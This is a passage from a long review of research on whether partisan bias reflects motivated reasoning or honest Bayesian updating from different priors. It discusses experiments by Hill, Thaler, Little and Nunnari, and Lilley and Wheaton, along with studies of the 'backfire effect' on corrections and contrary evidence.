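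new odds the person holds = odds the evidence supports × wish factor × likelihood ratio

The wish factor enters the formula the same way as a likelihood ratio from an earlier piece of evidence. Suppose two voters are each 80% confident that the economy has improved, one because of a wish factor of 4 and no relevant evidence, the other because of an honest report with a likelihood ratio of 4 and no wish. Both then see the weak jobs report from the earlier example, which has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and drop to 67%. An observer couldn't tell from how they update which voter is motivated, however precisely the observer measured their beliefs and the evidence.

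Motivated and unmotivated learners can look the same only if the motive affects the prior and nothing else. If the motive also changed the likelihood ratio, as Kahan believes it does, an experimenter who knew the correct ratio could detect it. An experimenter could also detect a motive that acted again each time the person received news, because the person's confidence would gradually rise even when the news was uninformative. No test of updating can detect a motive that has already had its effect by the time the study begins.

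The wish can also distort beliefs that the person has no feelings about. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, assumes that people have directional motives only about a few core beliefs but want a coherent picture of the world, so they adjust related beliefs to fit. The coin-flipping source shows how this could happen. A reader with no wish, whose evidence supports even odds, would drop from 50% to 25% after the denial and still trust the source at 50%. With a wish factor of 9, the same reader would start at 90%, drop to 75% and trust the source at only 17%, despite having no wish about the source itself.

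This is a serious problem for the cold account, which often explains partisan disagreement by differences in trust. If Republicans distrust climate scientists, that may explain why the consensus message did not move them. But the distrust may itself result from not wanting climate change to be true.

### What 51 experiments on partisan bias measured

The same problem applies to the largest summary of the experimental evidence, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 American participants. In each experiment, researchers presented nearly identical information that either suited participants' politics or did not. Some used a fictitious study and changed its results but not its methods, a design that goes back to a 1979 experiment on the death penalty. Others attributed the same policy to different parties. Ditto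 and colleagues left out Taber and Lodge's experiments on gun control and affirmative action because the arguments on the two sides differed too much in content.

The average correlation between how congenial the information was and how favorably people judged it was 0.245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the ratings of congenial and uncongenial information. The correlation did not differ meaningfully between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Some psychologists had expected conservatives to be more biased, because studies have linked conservatism with dogmatism and a strong need for order. A separate study by Guay and Johnston (2022), which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues re-examined in a replication report, also found "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis".

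Jonathan Baron and John Jost raised several objections to the meta-analysis, which Ditto et al. (2019) recount in their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*. One was that the researchers who ran the original experiments had picked topics likely to produce equal bias on both sides, so the symmetry might not hold for politics in general. Ditto et al. answer that the topics included many of the most contentious in American politics, such as abortion, immigration and taxes, and that most of the original researchers were not trying to compare liberals with conservatives. They admit, however, that they cannot show the topics are representative. The symmetry is therefore best read as an average over the topics psychologists have chosen to study.

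Baron and Jost's other main objection was that the experiments do not show bias, because it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". Ditto et al. reply with Kahan's argument that people should judge the quality of evidence by something other than their prior beliefs. For that reason, they had kept experiments that asked people to judge the information itself, and excluded those that measured only people's general attitudes after they read it.

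This reply is not enough. As the coin-flipping source shows, people with no motive can judge the quality of the same evidence differently because their priors differ, so measuring those judgments did not protect Ditto et al. from the objection.

The reply is stronger for judgments about things participants can check for themselves. Someone who is confident that the death penalty deters murder has reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a study that finds otherwise, but no reason to misjudge its sample size. But the meta-analysis also includes much looser judgments, such as whether people approve of a politician's behavior or support a proposed policy. A party's endorsement tells voters something about a policy they have never heard of. In Little and Nunnari's experiment on ballot propositions, an endorsement from a participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as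 an argument in favor. Little and Nunnari point out that this would be reasonable for anyone who sincerely believed their party tends to support better policies.

Ditto et al. also compare their experiments with studies of prejudice, in which people mark the same essay lower when they think a woman wrote it. Most people would call that bias, and most of the scientists and members of the public Ditto et al. discuss use the word for partisan judgments too. But someone might mark the essay down because of a false belief about women, without wishing that women wrote worse essays. So although the comparison is a good argument for calling partisan judgments biased, it gives little reason to conclude that a directional motive caused the bias.

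Liberals and conservatives would produce similar correlations if they were equally eager to defend their side, but also if they were equally confident in their prior beliefs, so the symmetry is not evidence for one account over the other.

### The case for a motive

One response to these criticisms from defenders of the hot account is *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (Ditto, Celniker and colleagues, 2024), which reviews the field and concludes that both motives and ordinary cognition contribute to partisan bias. It calls for researchers to stop arguing about whether partisans are rational and to study what predicts the bias and which mechanisms produce it. This would avoid some fruitless disputes about the meaning of "rational", but researchers who want to know the mechanism would still face the identification problem of distinguishing a wish from a prior.

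Daniel Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, offers a more direct defense in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023). He accepts that the usual replies to the critics fail.

Williams thinks the debate has stalled because neither side has a developed theory of why belonging to a party would motivate people's beliefs. He proposes that supporting a party makes people want to advocate for its interests, which turns them into unconscious press secretaries. A press secretary's job is to find the best available defense of whatever the president has done. This motive differs from the one in Kahan's account, where people mainly want to stay in good standing with their group, although the two could easily work together.

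A theory of this kind could help explain why partisans hold sets of beliefs that have no obvious logical connection. In the United States, for example, a person's views on abortion predict their views on climate change and the minimum wage. Partisans have also revised their beliefs substantially and quickly when their party changed its position. A press secretary would likewise defend whatever positions the party held and change them when it did. But Williams also gives a cold explanation. People in the same party share news sources, friends and trusted leaders, and most voters have to rely on people they trust for answers to complicated policy questions. When their party changes its position, they may follow because they trust its judgment, as patients do when a doctor changes a recommendation.

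Williams argues that his theory explains the evidence as a whole better than the alternatives do. Comparing theories this way is reasonable when no single observation can decide between them. His theory also has the advantage of predicting which beliefs a motive should distort, namely those useful for defending the party. How much his argument should persuade researchers depends on how plausible they already find the motive, just as voters' judgments of new evidence depend on their prior beliefs.

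### Fair updating from a biased starting point

Suppose someone is Little's kind of motivated reasoner, whose wishes have shaped their prior but who has handled every piece of evidence correctly since. In one sense, such a person is open-minded. Compare the reader with a wish factor of 9 to a reader with no wish, when both have evidence that supports even odds. If independent sources of the coin-flipping kind deny the claim one after another, each denial divides the odds by three. The reader with no wish drops below 5% after three denials, and the other does after five, because it takes two denials to cancel the wish. The motive delays persuasion but doesn't prevent it, which is good news for anyone trying to inform the public.

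But the belief is still distorted at every step. After the first denial, this reader is 75% confident in a claim that the evidence makes only 25% likely, and might vote on that basis. Bayes' rule cannot correct the error because it only governs how beliefs change. Political evidence also tends to be scarcer and more disputed than five clear denials, so correcting the belief could take longer than an election or a career.

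A person can also acquire a distorted prior through one-sided reading, as some of Taber and Lodge's students may have done. Tappin and Gadsby note that someone might combine information correctly without correcting for the one-sided way they collected it. Such a person would pass any later test of fair updating.

So the Bayesian defense of voters covers only how they respond to new information. Evidence that partisans update correctly would not explain why they believed different things in the first place. Their confidence could still often come from feelings and wishes, as Taber and Lodge suspect, even if they updated perfectly. But if these motives affect only priors, Taber and Lodge cannot use the way people update as evidence for them. To detect such a motive, a researcher has to study the prior as it forms, or change what people want to believe while holding the evidence constant.

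## Experiments that try to isolate the motive

To show that a motive has distorted how someone interprets evidence, an experimenter needs to know how the same person would have interpreted it without the motive. Some researchers fix the accuracy of the evidence so that they can calculate how much people should change their beliefs. Others ask people in advance how they would respond to the evidence, send messages that shouldn't change their beliefs, change the order of the evidence, or try to change what people want.

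### Signals of known accuracy

In September 2015, Hill recruited 990 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each judged two political statements, one that favored Democrats if true and one that favored Republicans. One statement was that median household income, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, under Barack Obama. (It had.)

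Participants first estimated the probability that the statement was true. A computer then gave them four signals, each "true" or "false", and they made a new estimate after each one. They knew the computer was right three times in four on average, so "true" had a likelihood ratio of 3 and "false" a ratio of 1/3. They had 20 seconds per answer, which left little time to look anything up. They could win ten cents a round, and reporting their true beliefs gave them the best chance of winning.

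Participants learned less from the signals than they should have. On the income statement, average confidence rose from 58% to 74%, when the typical mix of three "true" signals and one "false" one should have raised it to 93%. Democrats, who had a motive to resist bad news about Obama, moved further than Republicans, going from 50% to 70% while Republicans went from 63% to 74%. On all six statements, the average Democrat and the average Republican both moved toward the truth.

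Across the political statements, Hill estimated that people gave signals 73% of the weight a Bayesian would. They gave 106% to signals that agreed with their first answer and 59% to signals that disagreed, a statistically significant difference. Because the signals were equally reliable in both directions, a Bayesian should not show this asymmetry.

The asymmetry may have little to do with politics, however. Hill sorted signals by whether they agreed with the participant's first answer, not by whether they suited the participant's party, and partisans showed no more asymmetry than the sample as a whole. In a second experiment, 395 people judged a statement about the hours of daylight in Doha, Qatar, on a day in January 2012. They also gave more weight to signals that agreed with their first answer, by 31 percentage points, compared with 44 points for political statements. The difference between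 the two results was well within the range of chance. Few people have any reason to prefer a particular answer about daylight in Doha, though they may want their first answer to have been right. There is some sign that politics also contributes, since the asymmetry was larger among people who vote in primaries and among self-described liberals and conservatives.

The percentages also describe only part of what participants did. Hill found that participants kept only 52 to 60% of their previous log odds from one round to the next, which pulls confidence back toward 50%. The table shows where a typical participant would end up after one signal, based on Hill's estimates.

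| Starting confidence | After a signal that agrees | Bayesian answer | After a signal that disagrees | Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 82% | 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 87% | 92% | 55% | 57% |

The person who starts at 60% under-reacts to the unwelcome signal. The person who starts at 80% also gives it too little weight, but ends up near the right answer because the earlier belief has faded. So a bias in how people weigh signals doesn't necessarily leave confident people with beliefs too favorable to their side.

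### Asking people for their own benchmark

Outside experiments, voters encounter little that resembles a computer announcing "true" or "false". Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, used real facts instead. Nobody can calculate the correct response to most real facts, so the researchers asked participants what their response would be.

In the study, 2,000 Americans each answered questions on five of nine issues. On policing, everyone guessed what share of the people shot and killed by police over a five-year period were black, according to a Washington Post database. The answer was 26.4%, and most people guessed higher. One randomly chosen group then gave their opinions on whether police are systemically racist and whether some police funding should go to social services. A second group learned the answer before giving their opinions. A third group said what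 they would think under each of three possible figures, including 26.4%, without learning which was right.

The third group claimed to be fairly open-minded, and their hypothetical opinions differed clearly from those of people who had not learned the facts. But people who had actually learned the facts gave much the same opinions as those who had not. Learning the facts changed opinions less than the third group's answers implied, by a statistically significant amount on five of the nine issues. Lilley and Wheaton attribute this difference to motivated reasoning.

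But people may be poor judges of how much a fact would sway them. Someone who answers the same question for three different figures on consecutive pages may also feel that the answers should differ. Lilley and Wheaton's main evidence for a motive is that the shortfall was larger for facts that went against a person's ideology. But they classed a fact as unfavorable to whichever side's typical guess was further from it, so the unfavorable facts were also the more surprising ones. If everyone says they would move twice as far as they really do, the shortfall will be largest for surprising facts, regardless of what people want to believe.

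The third group eventually learned the real figures too. On the question they had already answered hypothetically, they mostly responded as they had predicted. But on a closely related question about the same issue, the shortfall was almost as large as for people who had made no prediction. A week later, the shortfall had partly returned on the first question. Lilley and Wheaton see the exercise as a narrow way to reduce bias. It may also have worked because people like to look consistent, which would explain why the benefit did not extend to the related question.

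### Messages that should change nothing

An experimenter can avoid the question of how much people should change their beliefs by sending them a message that should not change their beliefs at all. The economist Michael Thaler does this in *The Fake News Effect*. Thaler wanted a new design because people tend to under-react to all evidence, which can hide a smaller effect of their wishes. Among earlier experiments that compared responses to good and bad news, Thaler counts three that found a stronger response to good news and five that did not.

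In June 2018, Thaler ran an experiment with 987 Americans on Mechanical Turk who passed its attention checks. They answered questions such as what the rate of murder and manslaughter was in 2016, given that it was 54 per million Americans in 2008, before Obama took office. Thaler paid them for giving their median, the number they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants judged how likely it was that the message came from True News.

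Suppose a participant guesses 55 and the message says "greater". True News would send that message if the answer is above 55, and she has just said that the chance of that is 50%. Fake News would send it if the answer is below 55, and the chance of that is also 50%. So for her:

new odds of True News = old odds of True News × (0.5 ÷ 0.5)

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the participant's trust in the source should not change. The same is true if the message is "less". It makes no difference that Republicans and Democrats guess different numbers, because each message refers to the participant's own guess. People who under-react to evidence should not change their answers either, because the message gives them no evidence about the source.

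Participants put the chance that a message came from True News at about 62% when it suited their party and 53% when it did not, a gap of 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6). Thaler also asked about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States. Participants trusted congenial messages 3.7 points more than messages on these topics, and uncongenial ones 4.8 points less. The estimated gap between congenial and uncongenial messages grew from about 4 points for people who felt almost the same about both parties to about 14 for those who rated them as far apart as the scale allowed.

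These effects are modest. Participants treated a congenial message as if it had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and an uncongenial one as if the ratio were about 0.8. By comparison, the "true" signals in Hill's experiment had a ratio of 3. The distortion still cost participants money. They averaged about 66 points out of a possible 100 on these judgments, while answering "five chances in ten" every time would have guaranteed 75.

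Thaler found a clear bias on eight of the nine political topics. In July 2019 he repeated the experiment with 982 people who preferred one party to the other. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 on new or reworded ones. The table shows how supporters of each party answered seven of the original questions, and whether the bias on each topic was statistically significant in the repeat experiment.

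| Question | Average guess, Republican supporters | Average guess, Democratic supporters | Correct answer | Significant bias in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murders and manslaughters per million Americans, 2016 | 56 | 50 | 53 | No |
| Percentage of job applicants with Black-sounding names who got a call back (9.65% for White-sounding names) | 12.3 | 8.1 | 6.45 | Yes |
| Girls' average math grade, out of 4 (3.04 for boys) | 3.06 | 3.09 | 3.15 | No |
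| Violent crimes per 100,000 people in Germany after it admitted Syrian refugees (224 before) | 288 | 239 | 228 | Yes |
| Percentage of scientists who say climate change is mostly due to human activity | 75 | 85 | 87 | Yes |
| Homicides a year in Australia after its 1996 gun law (320 before) | 230 | 184 | 319 | Yes |
| Percentage of partisan journalists who are Republicans | 37 | 42 | 20 | No |

Supporters of both parties showed the bias. It may have been stronger among Democrats, but Thaler warns that the Republicans in the sample were unusually lukewarm. Only 76% of them approved of Donald Trump's performance, compared with 87% of Republicans in a Gallup poll at the time. Age, income, education, race, gender and religion made little difference to the bias.

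On political topics, participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News, but on neutral topics they did not trust it more. This can happen because the false message is sometimes the one a participant would like to hear. If a Republican has guessed too high a murder rate for the Obama years, for example, only Fake News will report that the real figure is even higher.

Half of the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow congenial messages than uncongenial ones, but the difference disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. In the replication, the difference in revisions was smaller and not quite significant (p = .055).

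If a wish caused the gap in trust, it did so by affecting how participants judged the incoming news, because their first guesses would already reflect any earlier effect of the wish on their beliefs. Thaler's result would then be evidence of the kind of motive that Little's argument does not rule out detecting.

The experiment's weak point is the first guess. Suppose a Republican quickly types 52 for the murder rate. When the question reappears on the next page, she thinks a little more and decides there is a 54.5% chance that the true figure is higher. If she considers the two sources equally likely, she should now give True News a 54.5% chance after "greater" and a 45.5% chance after "less". Slightly revising her estimate in her party's direction therefore produces a 9-point gap, as large as the average in the experiment.

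Thaler acknowledges that this sort of misreporting could reconcile the results with Bayes' rule. He replies that participants spent about 15 seconds on congenial and uncongenial messages alike. But they could have the second thought after either kind of message, so the timing does not rule it out. The neutral topics do not rule it out either, because partisans have no party line to remember on a topic such as latitude. On the other hand, the explanation works only if first guesses lean systematically against people's considered views, even though Thaler paid for accurate guesses. The second thought might itself be wishful. Thaler's experiment is stronger evidence for a motive than Hill's, but it depends on people knowing their own medians to within a few percentage points of probability.

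### Changing the order of the evidence

Political news rarely comes as a statement that the truth is above or below one's own guess. Little and Nunnari looked for a test that would work with ordinary arguments, and they based it on the fact that a Bayesian's final belief does not depend on the order of the evidence.

Suppose a voter thinks there is an even chance that a ballot measure is a good one. For her, an endorsement from her own party has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an argument against the measure has a ratio of 1/2. Her final odds are the same either way:

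1 × 3 × ½ = 1 × ½ × 3 = 1½

She ends at 60% in both cases. The rule holds even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another. For example, a memo might recommend the measure, with an author who is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or someone who flipped a coin. If the voter reads the memo first, she moves to 75%, then to 100% if she learns that the expert wrote it or back to 50% if she learns that the coin-flipper did. If she learns who the author is before reading the memo, she still ends at 100% for the expert and 50% for the coin-flipper.

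A motive can make the order in which a voter sees evidence affect her conclusion. If she already knows that her party backs a measure, she may skim the argument against it and soon forget it, but she has no such reason to skim if she reads the argument before learning her party's position. Her party's endorsement should therefore have a larger effect when she sees it first. A researcher can test this without knowing the correct likelihood ratio for either the endorsement or the argument.

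For their first study, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 American partisans, about half from each party. Participants considered six real state ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties. One was Colorado's 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Some participants saw two Democrats who supported the measure and two Republicans who opposed it, while others saw Republican supporters and Democratic opponents. All the politicians and their positions were real. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure, and the researchers randomly chose whether the argument or the endorsements came first.

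As in most studies, the participants behaved like partisans. They rated an argument about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when it agreed with their initial view of the measure. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party made them about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the measure. But the endorsement did not have a larger effect when it came first; the estimated difference was 0.8 points in the opposite direction, with a standard error of 0.9. People also did not remember an argument significantly better when they had known beforehand that it suited their party's position.

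Little and Nunnari call this strong evidence against motivated processing in this setting. It is good evidence against a large effect, but the arguments changed support only a little, which limits how large the effect could have been. Reading an argument for a measure rather than one against it raised support by 4 to 5.5 points, depending on the statistical model. If seeing an endorsement first had made people ignore every inconvenient argument and treat convenient ones as usual, the order effect would have been half as large as the effect of the arguments, or 2 to 3 points. The data rule out an order effect of more than about 1 point, so people could have been discounting inconvenient arguments by a third or more without the study detecting it.

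The test also assumes that people do not reinterpret an argument after reading it. Each participant read only one argument per measure, three or four sentences long. Someone who then learned which party was behind the measure, and so disliked the argument's conclusion, could easily have dismissed the argument. The distortion would then be equally large in both orders. It would also be equally large if a person gave an endorsement more weight than it deserves out of loyalty. So the result mainly concerns whether knowing the party's position changes how people take in other information.

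### Giving people a side to argue

In their second study, Little and Nunnari left parties out and used a writing task to create a motive. Another 1,500 partisans considered three of the ballot measures. For each one, the researchers randomly assigned them to write an argument for or against it, with a possible bonus if the argument was persuasive. Everyone read four short pieces of information about the measure. Some participants learned their side before reading, and others learned it afterward.

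Among people who learned their side after reading, those assigned to argue for the measure were about 7 percentage points more likely to support it than those assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was almost 12 points. The extra 4.7 points are the effect of knowing one's side before reading. This effect was clearly distinguishable from zero and suggests that, as with the accuracy motive in Kunda's review, having the goal in advance affects how people read. The 7-point difference shows little about how people took in the information, because people who write an argument may persuade themselves as they think of new reasons.

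Little and Nunnari tried to find out what participants who learned their side early did differently. They had asked for opinions after each piece of information. While reading the second, third and fourth pieces, participants who knew they would argue for the measure became about 2 points more favorable to it relative to those who knew they would argue against it. This shift accounts for roughly half of the order effect. Participants who knew their side early were also slightly more likely to use information that supported it in their arguments. These analyses are only suggestive, because the researchers chose them after seeing the data. The memory test they had planned in advance showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

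Because sides were assigned at random, different prior beliefs cannot explain the order effect. Participants were also unlikely to be reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since both groups knew their side by the time they gave their final opinion. But their goal was to win an argument, and a person can want that without wanting the measure to be good. Someone looking for usable material will pay more attention to the points on their own side. If they then judge the measure by what they remember, their opinion will shift even if they never wished to believe anything in particular.

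This is close to Williams's idea of partisans as unconscious press secretaries. Few voters write arguments for a bonus, but arguing is part of the job for activists and politicians. Little and Nunnari suggest that researchers concerned about biased reasoning in a democracy should pay more attention to politicians and less to voters. Their participants were ordinary members of survey panels, so applying the results to politicians remains conjecture.

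### Changing what people want

Assigning people a side gives them a reason to want one conclusion. Some researchers instead try to change the needs that are supposed to lie behind partisan wishes. In *When and How Different Motives Can Drive Motivated Political Reasoning*, Robin Bayes, James Druckman and colleagues (2020) point out that most studies consider only what partisans in general might want to believe, without separating the kinds of motive that could make them want to believe it. The distinction matters for the hot accounts, because a message that reassured Kahan's partisans about their place in a group might have no effect on Williams's press secretaries.

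It is hard to stir up a political motive without also giving people political information. If a researcher reminds Republicans what their party stands for, they may become more loyal, but they may also learn or recall something about the issue. In a 2024 conference abstract, *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that earlier attempts all had this flaw and describes an experiment on more than 2,000 Americans meant to avoid it.

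Participants first answer a set of questions. About a week later, the researchers tell some that they did well or badly, and others that their answers were similar to or different from everyone else's. They assign this feedback at random and reveal the deception at the end. The feedback is meant to affect the need to think well of oneself and the need to belong, both of which might draw people to a party. Participants then play a version of Hill's game with two statements, one about unemployment that is awkward for Democrats and one about the deficit that is awkward for Republicans. If these needs drive partisan bias, people told that they did badly or do not fit in should resist signals that are awkward for their party more than others do.

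The abstract describes the plan for this comparison but not the result. The design improves on earlier ones in one respect: false feedback about a quiz contains no information about unemployment, so it should not change how a Bayesian interprets the signals. It could still change how confident people are in their own judgment. Someone who has just been told that they did badly, or that most people disagree with them, has a legitimate reason to trust their own opinion less and the computer more. That would work against the predicted effect and could hide it. Merola measures participants' confidence in every round, which should help to separate the predicted effect from the effect of changes in confidence.

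### Why Thaler finds a bias and the ballot-measure study does not

Little and Nunnari, like Thaler, tried to rule out honest inference, but they reached the opposite conclusion about partisans who merely evaluate information. This is probably partly because the motives differed in strength. Thaler asked about crime, guns, refugees and climate change, which the parties had fought over for years. Little and Nunnari needed measures with genuine support in both parties so that they could vary the endorsements without lying. A participant who learns that two Republicans oppose ranked-choice voting in Colorado may care very little whether they are right. Thaler's results show how much the strength of the motive matters, since the bias was far smaller among people with weak party preferences, and the questions he added or reworded for the replication produced a gap only half as large as the original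 ones did.

How the experimenters introduced their topics may also have contributed to the difference. Thaler opened most political questions by summarizing a dispute, such as whether Obama had been too soft on crime. Little and Nunnari opened with a neutral description of the measure. In three experiments, Groenendyk and Krupnikov found that politics makes people think of conflict more than deliberation, and that labeling information "political" was enough to make people argue against it and to move their opinions further apart. They found no such tendency without the label. This would also explain why bias appeared in the second ballot-measure study, where participants' task was to argue. It explains the first study less well, because participants there saw party labels next to politicians' names and still showed no order effect.

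Familiar topics also give people more to draw on. Someone who has heard about gun control for years can quickly find a reason to doubt an unwelcome message, which is how Taber and Lodge expect motivated reasoning to work. But familiarity also makes the cold explanation of Thaler's result more plausible. The second thought that could produce the gap in trust depends on half-remembered partisan claims, and almost nobody has any about a ballot measure they have just encountered.

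Finally, the two tests differ in how sensitive they are to bias. Thaler's messages carried no information about whether the source was honest, so even a slight lean toward one's own party would show. Real arguments have content, and people who respond mainly to that content may show little bias, which is a reason to expect smaller distortions outside the laboratory than Thaler found in it. But political news often gives people almost as little to judge by as his messages did, as when a voter sees a headline from an unfamiliar website and knows little besides its conclusion.

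The topics and the methods changed together, so nobody can yet tell how much each contributed. Little and Nunnari doubt that their method would work on an issue like abortion, since people already know where the parties stand and would pay little attention to an unusual endorsement. Thaler's method is easier to apply to other topics, because it works for any question with a numerical answer. Researchers could randomly assign which party people are told supports an obscure ballot measure, ask them to estimate the measure's effect, and then send them the message "greater" or "less". If the gap in trust disappeared, that would suggest that Thaler's result depends on old, familiar disputes. If it remained, the order test would probably be missing something.

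## Whether contrary evidence pushes people further away

The distortions that Hill and Thaler measured would slow a voter's learning or bias it slightly. For decades, many researchers believed that contrary evidence had a much stronger effect, often making people hold a political belief more firmly. In a 1944 book on a presidential campaign, Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues described "boomerangs", people who resented what they read or heard and moved the opposite way. If contrary evidence usually had this effect, giving people accurate information would do more harm than good.

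### The death penalty experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford University study, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 48 undergraduates with firm opinions on the death penalty, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that murder rates were higher where it was in force.

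Students first saw a card with only the result of a study. They then read about its methods, some criticisms and a reply, and wrote down their thoughts. They rated each study on a scale from −8 to +8, and used the same scale to report how much their own views had changed. Guess and Coppock later gave 118 people the same task online as part of a larger experiment, reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018).

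| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study that found the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

The quality ratings show a prior attitude effect, which can also occur without a motive. The reported changes in attitude seem harder to explain without one. Two equally strong studies with opposite results should cancel out, but supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Lord and colleagues concluded that the mixed evidence had polarized both groups.

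One detail of the 1979 results fits this conclusion poorly. After seeing only the result cards, both groups reported moving toward whatever each study had found. Supporters moved up by 1.3 after a favorable result and down by 0.7 after an unfavorable one, and opponents moved up by 0.4 and down by 0.9. They resisted results that contradicted their views only after reading the details of each study and the criticisms of it that the researchers supplied.

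The larger problem is that the students judged for themselves how much their views had changed. Someone who has just explained in writing why the other side's study is flawed may feel more convinced even if their view hasn't changed. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on the death penalty when they asked people how much they had changed, but not when they compared people's answers before and after. On affirmative action, people didn't report polarizing either.

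Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people occasionally shift from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Their data also suggest that thinking about the topic causes the shift, even without new evidence. The original experiment could not have shown this because all 48 students read the same mixed evidence, which left no comparison group. Taber and Lodge compared attitudes before and after, and found clear polarization only on affirmative action.

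### Corrections that seemed to backfire

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) revived interest in the idea. Students in its experiments read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and some students' versions also included a correction. One article reported the Bush administration's claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Its correction described the 2004 Duelfer Report, which concluded that Iraq had no such weapons when the United States invaded.

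Among conservatives, 34% of those who read only the claim thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction, according to a newspaper report that Nyhan reproduces in *Corrections research in Washington Post*. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect", and found another case when they corrected a claim about tax cuts. Lodge and Taber's theory can explain the effect, because someone who searches memory for reasons to reject an unwelcome correction may end up with more of those reasons in mind than before.

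The figures are dramatic, but the Iraq experiment had only 130 participants, so each condition can have included only a few dozen conservatives. The question may also have contributed to the result. Suppose a conservative thinks there is a 50% chance that the weapons are still in Iraq, a 30% chance that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them, and a 20% chance that they never existed. If the correction persuades him only that there are no weapons to be found, the first possibility drops out and the second rises to 60%. He would appear to have moved away from the correction, although he had accepted part of it. This can't be the whole explanation, since most participants had probably already heard that nobody had found any weapons.

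Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, used the same approach on a much larger scale. In five experiments, they showed more than 10,100 people misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without corrections, on 52 issues. They deliberately included polarized issues on which backfire seemed likely, but found no backfire. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) gives their results by ideology. Corrections made liberals' beliefs significantly more accurate on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. On the remaining issues, the corrections had no clear effect.

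An earlier draft had reported one exception among its first 36 topics. The exception was again Iraq's weapons, as the journalism institute Poynter (2016) noted, and even there a more simply worded correction did not backfire. Testing many topics and several ideological groups on each should occasionally produce such a result by chance.

One related finding has held up better. Guess and Coppock point out that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to get vaccinated, and that a second experiment, on flu vaccine, found the same. But this finding concerns what people intend to do rather than what they believe. A person can accept that a vaccine doesn't cause a particular illness and still come away more nervous about vaccination.

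### Looking for backfire where theory predicts it

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments to look for this effect, which they call "backlash", in attitudes as well as beliefs. They recorded each person's opinion, then randomly assigned people to different information and compared the groups.

The first experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub. Some saw charts from an invented study suggesting that gun control reduces gun deaths and assaults, others saw charts suggesting the opposite, and a control group saw neither. The evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by 7 percentage points among people who had favored them and by a statistically insignificant 3 points among people who had not. The evidence for gun control changed support by no more than 2 points in either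 group. Opinions on specific gun policies hardly changed.

In the second experiment, 1,170 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each watched two videos. Most saw arguments about the minimum wage. The federal minimum was $7.25 an hour at the time, and everyone was then asked what it should be. The table compares people who saw two videos on the same side with people who saw one from each side.

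| Change in preferred minimum wage | Opponents of an increase | Moderates | Supporters of an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos in favor | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |

Supporters moved at least as far in response to uncongenial videos as to congenial ones, contrary to what asymmetric updating predicts. Opponents moved less than supporters in both directions.

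For their third experiment, Guess and Coppock returned to the death penalty, with 683 people who had firm views on it. They randomly assigned each person to read about two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, or a pair that included mixed or inconclusive results. Compared with two studies against deterrence, two studies in favor raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike. The 118 people in the earlier table took part in this experiment. They said that mixed evidence had pushed their views further apart, but the comparison between randomly assigned groups shows that both sides moved in the direction of the evidence.

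Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 of those were statistically significant. The other estimate was tiny and well within the margin of error.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide backfire in individuals. If nine people in ten move 5 points toward the evidence and the tenth moves 5 points away, the average still moves 4 points toward it. They therefore checked whether information made opinions more spread out, as backfire in a minority would tend to do. It did not on gun control, and they found no reliable sign of it on the death penalty. Opinions on the minimum wage did spread out in some groups, but this would also happen if everyone moved toward the evidence by different amounts. They then used a statistical model to predict each person's response from their politics and background, and the model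 did not clearly predict backfire for anyone. They suspect that people might still move away from evidence in settings where opponents routinely insult each other, but their experiments did not test this.

### Persuasion in parallel

In the book draft *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) generalizes from these results, arguing that people with very different starting views move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, after seeing the same persuasive information. The shift is usually small, around 5 percentage points for an opinion article or a video, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

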